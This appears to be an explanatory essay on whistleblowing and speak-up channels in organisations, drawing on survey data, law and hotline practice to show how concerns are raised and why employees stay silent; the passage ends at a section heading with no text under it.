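# Speak-up channels and whistleblowing in organisations: how they work and whether employees use them

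## How a concern gets from an employee to someone who can act

A speak-up channel is any route an organisation provides for raising a concern outside ordinary conversation with one's manager. Many channels are telephone helplines, email addresses or web platforms. *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, from the Norwegian anti-corruption research centre U4, also lists letter boxes and meetings with a designated person. Employees often know about a fraud or a danger but lack the power to stop it. A channel is supposed to inform the directors and senior managers who have that power, since they often do not know about the problem.

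The usual argument for hotlines rests on figures like those that the Harvard business scholar Eugene Soltes cites in *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018) from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. In its 2016 survey, tips to the organisation exposed nearly 40 per cent of cases. Frauds exposed by a tip had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 months for those found by law enforcement. This gap does not prove that hotlines shorten frauds, because tips may expose the kinds of fraud that colleagues can spot early.

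### What counts as whistleblowing

Most researchers start from a definition that the American management scholars Near and Miceli published in *Organizational Dissidence* in 1985. They defined whistleblowing as the disclosure, by present or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to act. The whistleblower in this definition lacks the authority to end the practice. A technician who tells the plant director about a faulty production line is therefore blowing the whistle, but a director who halts the line is not. An internal auditor who reports wrongdoing is also a whistleblower, even though reporting it is part of an auditor's duties.

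Scholars at the time disagreed about who had to receive a report for it to count as whistleblowing. Some reserved the word for people who went to the press or the authorities. Near and Miceli also counted complaints made inside the organisation, because going around the chain of command challenges it whether or not outsiders find out. Their wording covers practices that are already wrong, and later usage also includes danger. In *What is whistleblowing?*, Protect, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, refers to "wrongdoing, risk or malpractice that affects others", which includes hazards that have not yet caused an accident. Whistleblowing here therefore means the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger, by a present or former member of an organisation, to someone who may be able to stop it.

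Many workplace complaints fall outside Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing. If an engineer thinks her company should buy a newer test rig and her manager thinks the old one will do, they have an ordinary disagreement about a decision that belongs to the manager. Near and Miceli expressly excluded suggestions for improvement like hers. If the manager shouts at her or refuses her request for flexible hours, she has a grievance, which is a complaint about her own treatment. If she finds that the company is shipping parts without testing them, she has a concern about harm to others.

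Scotland's Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO), who oversees whistleblowing in the country's health service, explains in *The difference between a grievance and a concern* that a person with a concern is usually a witness and that the issue is one of public interest. The British government's guidance *Whistleblowing for employees* similarly excludes bullying, harassment and discrimination unless the particular case is in the public interest.

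Employees often raise personal grievances and whistleblowing concerns together, and one issue can be both. Dangerous overtime is a matter of working conditions, but INWO classes persistent pressure on a team to work it as whistleblowing because tired staff may hurt someone. When a person raises both kinds of complaint at once, INWO expects the organisation to discuss all of them, send each to its own procedure, and ask what outcome the person wants. It also forbids recording a concern as whistleblowing against the wishes of the person who raised it. The choice of procedure can affect confidentiality. Protect points out that fairness in a grievance procedure may entitle the accused to know the basis of the complaint, and the employee's name is then hard to withhold.

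### From the test bench to the boardroom

Suppose an engineer works for a company that makes brakes for lifts, where every batch must pass an overload test before it ships. While looking for something else, she opens the record of a batch that shipped in March and sees that her manager signed it as a pass on a day when the test rig was in pieces for repair.

A concern has to pass through several steps between that record and a director who could recall the brakes, and the losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that there were six steps and each independently passed on 90% of the concerns that reached it. Only about 53 in 100 would get through, which is a reason not to judge a channel by its best step.

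An engineer who notices an odd date first has to decide whether anything is wrong. Someone may have mistyped it, or borrowed a rig from another site. Near and Miceli expected people to conclude that an activity is wrongful when the evidence is unambiguous and the activity conflicts with their own values or the organisation's stated ones. Evidence also matters when people decide whether to report. For *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that observers were more likely to report wrongdoing when they had convincing evidence and the wrongdoing was serious. With only one odd date to go on, the engineer may decide that nothing is wrong, and she then won't be counted among employees who saw wrongdoing and stayed silent.

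An employee who judges the matter serious still has to decide whether to speak up. According to Near and Miceli, she considers whether she knows where to report it, whether reporting would work, whether there is a quieter remedy, and what harm it might bring her. She is likely to fear retaliation, which means harm done to someone because they raised a concern; British sources call it detriment. But in a survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80 per cent put the prospect of getting something done among their two most important motives, while about 40 per cent put protection from retaliation there. Some organisations appoint a confidential adviser with whom she could talk through the decision before committing herself.

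She then needs someone other than her manager to report to. An internal report goes to someone inside the organisation, such as the head of quality or the compliance office, or to a firm acting for it. Many companies hire such a firm to run an externally managed line, a telephone or web channel whose operator passes reports back to the company. She could instead make an external report to the lift-safety regulator, the police or another public authority, or a public disclosure to a newspaper, a campaign group or the public at large. People inside the company can pull the test data the same day if they want to, and a regulator may be able to compel them to. A journalist can do neither, but can make the matter very hard for the company to ignore.

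She must also decide whether to report anonymously, so that not even the recipient knows who she is, or confidentially, so that the recipient knows but restricts who else may know. If she reports anonymously, she does not have to trust the recipient's discretion, though her manager may still guess who she is if only four people ever open batch records. A confidential report lets an investigator ask her follow-up questions, but it protects her only as long as everyone who knows her identity keeps it secret.

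An employee who picks the company's hotline needs it to work. Soltes tested this by sending four invented inquiries, about financial manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination, to nearly 250 firms. He met at least one obstacle at a fifth of them. Of the 53 obstacles, 20 were links to an outside provider's generic page, where a persistent employee might still find a way to report. Another 13 were incomplete or dead web pages, and two were disconnected telephone lines. Soltes suspects neglect more than bad faith, with firms setting up a working line and then failing to maintain it.

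The International Organization for Standardization's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) divides a company's handling of a report into four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. During the assessment, someone decides what the report is about and who should handle it, and a careless reader can misdirect it. Two of the firms that Soltes tested treated his question about manipulated accounts as a matter for the local human resources manager. This is an easy mistake for people who mostly handle personnel complaints. In 2016, such complaints made up 72 per cent of reports to the largest outside provider of hotlines. If our engineer adds that her manager has been short with her lately, her report about untested brakes may be filed as "conflict with supervisor" or, worse, sent to the manager for comment.

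More than 90 per cent of the firms answered Soltes promptly. But he was asking for guidance, so their replies don't show whether they investigate allegations. He quotes a forensic audit manager at ADT, an American home-security company whose ethics line received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. The manager said that before 2014, nobody adequately investigated the ones that called for action. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to a single theft scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. Investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

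The brake case needs an investigator who does not answer to the manager and who secures the repair log and the rig's raw data before questioning him. The company must then decide whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the person who reported it, two decisions that Near and Miceli distinguish. They proposed that an organisation is more likely to stop when it has another way of operating and expects inaction to harm it, and more likely to punish when it can easily do without the employee. These predictions came from theories of power and had little data behind them in 1985. If they hold, a company with one test rig and a full order book is less likely to stop, and a junior engineer who reports the problem is more likely to be punished.

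An employee who reports a concern should also get an answer. A company might quietly recall a batch and discipline a manager without telling her, and to her this would look like being ignored. Near and Miceli observed that some people whose internal reports don't lead to suitable action report again, this time publicly. An employee who hears nothing may therefore go public about a problem the company has already fixed.

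The board is the last step. Directors rely on board reporting, which is regular information on the number, nature, handling and outcome of reports. It often includes the reporting rate, which is the number of reports received in a year per 100 employees, and the substantiation rate, which is the share of investigated reports found to be wholly or partly true. Directors do not need to see most reports individually, but they do need to see one about a skipped safety test on lift brakes. A quarterly total can reduce that report to "product quality: 1, closed", and an executive who would rather not explain the skipped test can also withhold it.

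### Why organisations have channels

American law did much to push organisations to set up reporting channels, starting with criminal sentencing. Since November 1991 federal courts have been able to reduce the fine of a convicted organisation that had an effective compliance programme, meaning a working system for preventing and detecting crime. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) requires such a programme to include a system through which employees can report or seek guidance "without fear of retaliation". The court gives the organisation a culpability score, which starts at 5, rises with aggravating facts such as managers' involvement, and drops by 3 for an effective programme. The score determines how a base fine is multiplied. With a base fine of $10 million, a drop from 5 points to 2 lowers the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. An organisation loses this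 reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence to the authorities.

US federal courts almost never grant the sentencing reduction for an effective compliance programme. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, counted 11 organisations that had received it among the 4,946 sentenced in thirty years. In fiscal 2025, one of the 36 organisations fined under the guidelines had an effective programme, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*. Almost 90 per cent of the organisations in Grilli and colleagues' count had no programme, which they take as a hint that organisations without one are more likely to be prosecuted. That may be so, but about 70 per cent also had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms seldom have compliance departments. Soltes notes that prosecutors consider a company's hotline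 when deciding whether and how to charge it, so the firms with the best programmes may never reach a sentencing judge. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how much the incentive has achieved.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress moved from incentive to obligation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002). Section 301 requires the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and audits, to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. The committee must also provide for "the confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of concerns about questionable accounting or auditing, although confidentiality and anonymity work quite differently. Committee members must be independent of management, and they may hire their own lawyers at the company's expense.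 The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces these requirements through its rule, *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, which directs stock exchanges to refuse a listing to any company that does not comply.

Section 301 would not have helped the engineer much, because untested brakes are not an accounting matter. In practice, the lines now handle more than the statute requires, and firms answered Soltes's questions about harassment and discrimination about as readily as those about money. Later laws also have a wider formal scope. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers breaches of EU law in fields from product safety to public health and applies to companies with 50 or more workers. California's SB 53 (2025) requires an internal channel at the largest AI developers.

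Sarbanes-Oxley left a gap in checking whether hotlines work. Soltes points out that auditors' traditional examination of internal controls does not include this check, and that regulators had not historically tested the lines either. He suggests that the FBI could call the numbers, as he did.

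## How many employees report, to whom, and why others stay silent

A well-run hotline can still receive almost no reports. People often confuse two measures of how much employees report. Pollsters ask employees whether they saw wrongdoing in the past year and whether they told anyone, which gives the share of witnesses who spoke up. Compliance departments count the reports in their records, which gives the reporting rate. An engineer who tells her manager about untested brakes counts as a reporter in the survey, but she adds to the reporting rate only if someone logs the conversation.

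### What witnesses say they did

In recent large surveys, between 43 and 72 per cent of witnesses to misconduct say they told someone. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American membership organisation, surveyed 2,845 employees of US businesses in 2023. According to *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (ECI, 2024), 46 per cent had observed misconduct. Of those, 64 per cent had reported it, down from 75 per cent in 2017. Reporting declined for all 21 kinds of misconduct on ECI's list. Reporting of falsified financial information, which is close to the subject for which Congress made hotlines compulsory, fell by 35 per cent.

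Outside the United States, reporting may instead be rising. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, surveyed more than 12,000 workers in 16 countries in 2024 and found that 25 per cent knew of misconduct in the past year. Of these, 64 per cent had raised it, up from 57 per cent in 2021 (*Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation*, 2024). ECI's worldwide reporting rate reached a record 72 per cent in 2023, according to the compliance writer Jaclyn Jaeger.

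The lowest figure comes from the polling company Gallup, which surveyed a representative sample of 21,543 US employees in May 2024. According to Andy Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*, 43 per cent of witnesses had reported. Ethisphere, a company that sells ethics assessments, has the most respondents, with about two million answers from hundreds of organisations between 2020 and 2024. In its *2024 Ethical Culture Report*, half of the witnesses had reported.

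| Survey | Saw wrongdoing | Witnesses who told someone | Silent witnesses per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, United States, 2023 | 46% | 64% | 17 |
| Kemp, United States, 2024 | 23% | 43% | 13 |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 16 countries, 2024 | 25% | 64% | 9 |
| Ethisphere, organisations it surveyed, 2020–24 | 5% | 50% | 2.5 |

The last column multiplies the share of employees who saw wrongdoing by the share of those witnesses who told nobody. The two American surveys differ less in this column than in either of the shares used to calculate it. One likely reason is that ECI asks about particular kinds of misconduct, such as favouritism in hiring, which helps people remember incidents, including ones they mentioned to someone at the time. On these figures, an American company with 1,000 staff should expect 130 to 170 to have seen wrongdoing in the past year and told no one. Several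 of them may have seen the same incident, so this is not a count of unreported incidents.

Ethisphere's low figure for witnesses needs more caution. Only 5 per cent of its respondents said they had seen misconduct, but another 9 per cent were unsure or declined to answer. Ethisphere counts both groups as witnesses when it warns of up to 75 unreported acts a year per 1,000 employees. Counting only the employees who said yes lowers that figure to 25.

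### Most of them tell their manager

Half of the reporters in Gallup's survey went to their manager first. Ethisphere let reporters tick every route they had used: 60 per cent had gone to their immediate manager, 36 per cent to human resources, 21 per cent to their manager's own manager and 14 per cent to compliance staff. Only 11 per cent had used a helpline and 7 per cent a web portal.

A shortage of formal channels does not explain this. Ethisphere's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025) covers the compliance programmes of 136 organisations, 99 per cent of which had a web tool for reports. Even so, the four routes that employees used most were people. A manager is nearby, knows the work and can often fix the problem quickly. But employees need another route if they suspect their own manager or if their manager does not want to hear about the problem. Junior staff also seem to find reporting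 harder. Kemp notes that in Gallup's survey, 55 per cent of managers and leaders who knew of unethical behaviour reported it, compared with 39 per cent of other employees who knew of it.

These habits explain how a company can have a very low reporting rate even when many people speak up. In Ethisphere's figures, five of every 100 employees see misconduct and 2.5 report it. If 11 per cent of those reporters use the helpline and another 7 per cent use the portal, the two channels receive reports from 0.45 people a year. A director who sees a rate of 0.45 reports per 100 employees might conclude that hardly anyone speaks up, even though half of the witnesses did.

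### What 134 Australian companies recorded

Much of the data on reporting rates comes from firms that sell reporting systems, but the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, has collected its own. *Insights from the ASIC whistleblower questionnaire* (ASIC, 2025) presents the answers of 134 companies to 47 questions about their policies and the reports they received between July 2024 and June 2025. ASIC chose companies mostly at random to fill quotas for industry, size and stock-market listing, and included extra ones from finance. The companies supplied their own figures, some of them approximate, which ASIC did not check. Half of the companies included staff outside Australia.

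Together, the companies had received 8,095 reports through their designated channels. The median rate was 0.22 reports a year per 100 employees, or about one for every 450 employees. The mean was higher, at 0.65, because thirteen companies received nearly three quarters of all reports. The ten mining companies in the sample received about 45 per cent of the total and had a median rate of 1.41, compared with 0.12 in healthcare and social assistance.

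Thirty companies, or 22 per cent, had received no reports. For a small company this may mean little. At the median rate, a company with 500 employees would expect 1.1 reports a year and, if reports arrive independently, would have a one-in-three chance of getting none. A company with 2,500 employees would expect 5.5, and its chance of getting none would be about 1 in 250. Yet six of the 80 companies of at least that size reported zero. Chance alone cannot plausibly explain all six. Their staff may take concerns elsewhere or keep quiet, or the company may not be recording the concerns it receives. ASIC suggests that companies with no reports check all of these possibilities.

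The records show quite different reporting routes from the surveys. Half of the reports came through a dedicated web page, 19 per cent through a hotline, and 11 per cent through direct conversations with managers and other authorised recipients. ASIC takes the popularity of web pages and hotlines as a sign that whistleblowers prefer them. But a web form records every report automatically, while a manager has to decide that a conversation was a whistleblowing report and then pass it on, which the survey evidence suggests many managers never do.

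ASIC also compared companies that trained their staff or offered a web page with companies that did not. The table gives median reporting rates.

| Employees | No web page | Web page | No training | Training on joining only | Training on joining and regularly after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 1,000–2,499 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 2,500–4,999 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
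| 5,000 or more | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

Companies with a web page had higher rates in every size band, and so did companies that repeated their training. Training people only when they join seems to do little, except perhaps at the largest companies. Employees may forget a phone number they saw in their first week.

ASIC concludes that well-informed employees are more likely to speak up. The figures are consistent with that, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Only about 11 of the 134 companies offered no training, so on average each figure in that column comes from fewer than three companies. Companies that train their staff also tend to do other things that might bring in reports. Among the largest companies, those that had asked staff for feedback on the programme had a median rate of 0.59, against 0.25 for those that had not. This is probably because companies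 that ask for feedback also have managers who listen, rather than because the survey itself doubles the number of reports. ASIC found the same difficulty with outside providers, whose apparent advantage almost vanished when it compared companies with similar channels.

ECI found a similar pattern among individual employees. US witnesses were 172 per cent more likely to report if their employer had at least a partly developed compliance programme than if it had a rudimentary one. The elements that mattered most included an advice line and an ethics officer. This too is a correlation, but a web page and an annual training session are cheap, so a company that has neither can reasonably try them before it has proof that they work.

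### Why the vendor's figure is seven times higher

NAVEX sells reporting software and publishes annual figures from its clients' records. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) gives a median reporting rate of 1.65 for 2025, the highest NAVEX has recorded. The data cover 4,052 organisations with 77 million employees and 2.37 million reports. Much of the difference between this rate and an Australian company's rate of 0.22 would come from which organisations are in the sample and what they count, so the lower rate does not by itself show that something is badly wrong at the company.

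NAVEX includes only organisations that received at least ten reports in the year. An organisation with 1,000 employees therefore needs a rate of at least 1.0 report per 100 employees to be included, and one with 500 employees needs at least 2.0. The thirty companies in ASIC's sample that received no reports would not have qualified. Without them, the sample's median is between 0.26 and 0.50, and applying NAVEX's full threshold would raise it further.

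The clients also differ in what they log. The median reporting rate was 1.06 among those that log only reports made by web form or hotline, and 2.36 among those that also log emails, letters and conversations with managers. A company can therefore raise its rate considerably by asking managers to record what they hear, even if no more employees speak up. NAVEX's total also includes inquiries, which made up 8 per cent of contacts.

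Geography also matters, since 82 per cent of the reports came from North America. ASIC quotes earlier NAVEX medians of 2.56 for North America and 0.94 for the Asia-Pacific region. It also quotes 2.21 as the 2024 median for all NAVEX clients, but NAVEX's own tables give that figure for clients that log every source and 1.57 for all clients. Safecall, another provider ASIC cites, reports an average of only 0.27, so reporting rates can differ several times over between two vendors' clients.

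Vendors' client lists include only organisations that have bought a system. In ASIC's sample, 48 companies had no dedicated web page, and their median rate was 0.05. NAVEX's figures are useful to a large American company that logs reports the way NAVEX's other clients do, but they don't measure how often employees in general use a speak-up channel. A high rate is not necessarily bad news, since the accounting scholars Stubben and Welch found fewer lawsuits at companies whose staff used the internal system more.

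### How frauds come to light

Another way to judge whether reports matter is to look at how known frauds were exposed. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common source. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24 per cent of the frauds. Customers supplied 21 per cent of the tips and vendors 11 per cent, which is a good reason to open the channel to outsiders too.

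Tips were the most common way of finding a fraud but not the quickest. Frauds exposed by tips had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 7 months for those caught by automated monitoring and 6 for those caught by surveillance. When people reported to a person rather than through a formal mechanism, they most often chose their direct supervisor, as in the employee surveys.

The study included only cases with a completed investigation and a culprit whom the examiner was reasonably sure of. It therefore leaves out frauds that nobody noticed, frauds that a manager ended informally, and tips that led nowhere. The 43 per cent is a share of solved cases, so it doesn't measure how likely a tip is to expose a fraud or what share of witnesses sent one. Most respondents were in-house examiners, so the study probably also over-represents organisations large or worried enough to employ one.

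The same problem affects a comparison that hotline vendors often cite. According to ACFE, organisations with a formal reporting mechanism had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud, against $150,000 for those without, and their frauds lasted 11 months instead of 17. A hotline may well stop frauds earlier, but it may also expose petty thefts that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. These small cases lower the median loss even if the large frauds continue unchanged.

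In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent, more than the auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. The researchers found their cases mainly through shareholder lawsuits, so the sample has few cases in which an internal report worked. If an employee tells the audit committee about an inflated invoice and the company corrects it before publishing its accounts, shareholders have nothing to sue over. The study shows that employees help expose even frauds that got past every internal control, and it probably understates their role in detecting fraud overall.

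### Fear and futility

The two main reasons witnesses give for staying silent are fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone will act, and they give them about equally often. In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, 34 per cent feared for their jobs and 34 per cent doubted that the organisation would do anything. Neither figure had changed since 2021. In Gallup's survey, 22 per cent thought that nobody would act and 20 per cent feared retaliation, according to Kemp. Another 9 per cent had reported something before and had a bad experience. Ethisphere found that 48 per cent gave each reason. Its respondents could choose several reasons, so many may have given both.

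Researchers on employee voice, meaning what employees choose to say to their superiors, had drawn the same distinction years earlier. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that silence sets in when employees share the beliefs that raising problems isn't worth the effort and that it is dangerous. Such beliefs spread through conversation, so an employee who has never reported anything can hear from colleagues that it would be pointless, and she is unlikely to test the claim herself.

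In *Implicit Voice Theories*, James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) looked at where such beliefs come from. Through interviews and surveys, they identified rules that people take for granted about speaking to a boss. Employees believed, for example, that they needed solid data or a solution first, that they should not go over the boss's head, and that speaking up damages careers. People apply these rules even to a boss who has given them no reason to. An approachable new manager may therefore inherit a silent team and mistake its silence for contentment. The rule against going over the boss's head is a particular obstacle for hotlines, which are meant to let employees do exactly that.

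### When protection changes nothing

We can write the employee's choice as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that someone acts on her report and *B* the good this would do, as she values it. Let *q* be the chance of retaliation and *C* its cost to her. She reports if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *C*.

All four quantities are her own estimates. A company may have an excellent record of investigating reports, but if she has never heard of it, her *p* stays low.

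Suppose the engineer with the test record for the lift brakes values the good done by a recall at 100 and the harm from retaliation at 150. She thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that anyone will act on her report and a 30 per cent chance that she will face retaliation for it. The company can respond in several ways.

| What changes | Chance of action | Expected good | Chance of retaliation | Expected cost | Does she report? |
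|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2 | 30% | 45 | No |
| Much better protection | 2% | 2 | 10% | 15 | No |
| Much better follow-up | 50% | 50 | 30% | 45 | Yes |
| Some of both | 20% | 20 | 10% | 15 | Yes |

Here, cutting the risk of retaliation by two thirds gains the company nothing, because the engineer expects so little from reporting that even the small remaining risk outweighs it. If writing up the evidence also takes her an evening, which she values at 3, she would stay silent even with a perfect guarantee against retaliation.

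With different numbers, fear matters most. An employee whose visa depends on her job might rate the harm from retaliation at 1,000. At a 30 per cent risk, the expected harm is 300, so she stays silent even if she is certain that the company will act. The surveys suggest that both kinds of employee are common, and whoever designs a channel needs to find out which kind they have.

In the United States, 49 per cent of people who reported misconduct in 2023 said they had experienced retaliation, down from 66 per cent in 2020, according to ECI. In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, the figure was 46 per cent. The most common forms in ECI's survey included being ignored by colleagues and getting unpleasant assignments, which are milder than dismissal. These figures cover only people who chose to report, and those who stayed silent may have correctly judged that their own risk was higher.

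Weighing the odds does not fully explain who reports. ECI found that employees who work on the road, for example at clients' premises, reported misconduct 78 per cent of the time, although 74 per cent of those who reported experienced retaliation. For remote workers, the figures were 59 and 42 per cent. Perhaps the travelling employees saw more serious misconduct, or learned about the risk only after reporting. Some people also report because they think it is their duty, without considering the odds.

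In ECI's analysis, disciplining wrongdoers after a substantiated report was associated with 34 per cent less retaliation, the largest reduction linked to any part of a compliance programme. Discipline also shows colleagues that reporting has an effect, if they find out about it. NAVEX points out that training and written warnings, which its clients used more in 2025, are often less visible to the workforce than a dismissal. A company can usually tell its staff that it acted on a report without naming anyone.

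### What people say they would do

In Ethisphere's survey, 93 per cent of respondents said they would report misconduct if they saw it, but 50 per cent of those who had seen misconduct had reported it. The obvious explanation is that saying you would report is easier than doing it. People who imagine misconduct usually picture a stranger who is clearly guilty, but what they see at work may be ambiguous and involve a colleague, such as an odd date on a test record.

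Another possible explanation is that the 93 per cent describes employees in general, while most witnesses may work in places where reporting is harder. In ECI's US survey, 87 per cent of people in workplaces with a weak ethical culture had observed misconduct, against 18 per cent where the culture was strong. ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), which draws on more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries, found that 61 per cent of witnesses reported misconduct where the speak-up culture was weak, compared with 82 per cent where it was strong. Some link was to be expected, because ECI's measure of that culture includes whether employees fear retaliation.

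For the same reason, a reassuring staff survey can mislead a board. In Ethisphere's data, 77 per cent of employees believed their organisation would enforce its policy against retaliation, and 87 per cent trusted their own manager to comply with it. A board that saw only these averages could miss a department where people have something to report but are afraid to do so.

People also give different reasons for staying silent about actual misconduct than about hypothetical cases. Among Ethisphere's respondents who said they would not report future misconduct, 43 per cent cited fear of retaliation and 34 per cent doubted that anyone would act. Among those who had seen misconduct and kept quiet, 48 per cent cited each reason. A company that asks only about hypothetical cases may therefore spend its money on reassuring people about retaliation and too little on following up the reports it already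 has.

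## Having an outside company run the reporting line

One reason to have an outside company run the line is that employees who fear retaliation may not want to ring a number their colleagues answer. ACFE and The IIA's *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* (2023) presents a worldwide survey of fraud examiners and members of the Institute of Internal Auditors (The IIA). Of those whose employers had a hotline programme, 54 per cent said an outside company ran at least part of it, and 11 per cent said an outside company ran all of it. Large American companies outsource far more. Outside operators ran more than 90 per cent of the telephone lines that Soltes checked, and two providers, NAVEX and Convercent, supplied 140 of the 154 web forms.

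### What the provider does with a report

Suppose the engineer who found the false test record for the lift brakes rings the number in her company's code of conduct at ten at night. An operator in a call centre answers and asks her a set of questions. The web forms that Soltes filled in asked where and when the problem occurred, who knew about it, how serious it was and how often it had happened. The operator types up her answers and reads the report back so the engineer can correct it.

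If an employee wants to remain anonymous, the operator leaves her name out of the report, and the provider should also withhold her telephone number or internet address from the company. The provider can't reliably remove clues to her identity from her account of what happened. If she explains which file she was looking for when she found the record she is reporting, her manager may recognise her.

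The provider then gives the engineer a case number, usually with a PIN or password, and forwards the report to whoever the company has chosen to receive it. An investigator who needs the batch number can leave a question with the provider, but the engineer gets it only if she logs in or calls back. Four of the telephone lines in Soltes's sample were answering machines or message services. Callers could leave an anonymous report on them, but the company couldn't ask follow-up questions unless the callers identified themselves.

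The provider's work normally ends there. It does not inspect the rig's repair log, decide whether the manager lied, stop the next shipment or protect the engineer from dismissal. Based on the replies he received, Soltes thought companies did most of the investigating themselves. Some also pay outsiders to investigate, as a separate service. In ASIC's sample, companies that outsourced investigations took an average of 62 days to complete one, compared with 40 days at companies that did not. Substantiation rates did not differ much once ASIC allowed for company size.

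The company pays the provider, decides who receives the reports and can end the contract. An engineer who reports a lift-safety problem through the line has therefore made an internal report, even though someone outside the company took it. She should not expect the provider to alert the regulator if her company does nothing.

An outside ombudsperson or law firm may do more than a call-centre operator, depending on the terms of the appointment. An ombudsperson with an independent mandate might discuss the engineer's options with her or press the company for an answer. A lawyer has professional duties, including confidentiality, but normally owes them to the client, which here is the company. Before giving her name, the engineer should ask whom the lawyer acts for and whether the lawyer is allowed to keep her name from the company. The title of ombudsperson doesn't guarantee independence from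 management. Soltes notes that at some firms the "ombudsman" who receives all reports is the chief compliance officer or the general counsel, the company's top lawyer.

### In-house, outside or both

Cost is a good reason to outsource. At the median reporting rate in ASIC's sample, a company with 5,000 employees receives 11 reports a year. Having one person available to answer the phone around the clock would take more than four full-time staff, not counting those needed to cover other languages. A provider can spread that cost over hundreds of clients.

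Providers also claim to do the job better. Lin, who was an executive at a company that sells outside reporting lines, argues in *Four Whistleblower Hotline Best Practices* that such a line reassures employees about anonymity, is inherently objective and has staff trained to capture all the necessary information. Soltes's trial of telephone reporting casts doubt on the claim about training. The quality of the written report depended so much on who took the call that he switched to web forms and email. One line cut him off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes, the second time while the person taking the report was finding him a PIN.

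The claim about anonymity is stronger. At one company in Soltes's study, an employee answered the supposedly anonymous line, told Soltes he had the wrong number, then realised her mistake and used caller ID to ring him back. Another company's anonymous address accepted email only from staff accounts. An outside provider can make such mistakes too, but its operators are less likely to know the caller and do not answer to the person accused.

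In-house staff who run a reporting line know the business. If an engineer at a brake company called to report that a test had been signed off on a day when the test rig was in pieces, the company's own compliance officer would see at once why that mattered and could ask about it during the call. An outside operator reading from a script might file it as a paperwork error. But in-house staff also have careers at the company, and the executive who sets their bonuses may want to know who called.

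Forty-three per cent of respondents to a survey by ACFE and The IIA said that their employers combined internal staff with an outside company. This seems the best choice for most organisations that can afford it, since employees who distrust the compliance office can use the outside line and those who dislike call centres can talk to someone they know. Reports from both routes should go into a single log. Otherwise two people may investigate the same concern without knowing it, and directors may see only some of the reports.

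### Who receives the forwarded report

Even when an outside company runs the line, someone inside has to oversee it. In ACFE and The IIA's survey, which allowed more than one answer, internal audit oversaw the line at 42 per cent of organisations, and compliance and the audit committee at 36 per cent each. In Soltes's account, some firms send every report to one official, while others have the provider sort them, so that accounting concerns go to internal audit and harassment to human resources. Sorting is faster, but it depends on the report being put in the right category, whether by an operator or through a drop-down menu.

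Sending every report to one official is also risky, because the board may never hear of a complaint that the official dismisses. A Canadian fraud examiner who had reviewed many companies' procedures told ACFE and The IIA that the compliance officer, who reports to the chief executive, often decides whether a complaint has merit. An American internal auditor described an arrangement in which people from human resources, security, legal, compliance and internal audit meet regularly to go through the reports and assign them. This makes it harder for one person to bury a report, but confidentiality is harder to protect because more people know about it.

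A rule for sorting reports doesn't help if it sends a report to the person it accuses. Suppose the engineer's company has told the provider to send product concerns to the head of quality, who is also the manager who signed the test record. He would receive her report the next morning. The company needs to give the provider a list of alternative recipients, such as the one below, before the first call comes in.

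| Whom the report accuses | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| An employee or manager with no role in handling reports | Compliance office, with a copy to internal audit |
| The head of compliance, or anyone else who normally receives reports | Chair of the audit committee |
| The chief executive or another senior executive | Chair of the audit committee |
| A member of the audit committee | Chair of the board or another independent director |

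The provider can follow this list only if its reporting form asks who was involved and what job they do. The provider's software must also block the accused person from seeing the case or receiving automatic alerts about it. The head of compliance often negotiates the provider's contract, so the audit committee should approve the list and any changes to it.

### Whether outside lines receive more reports

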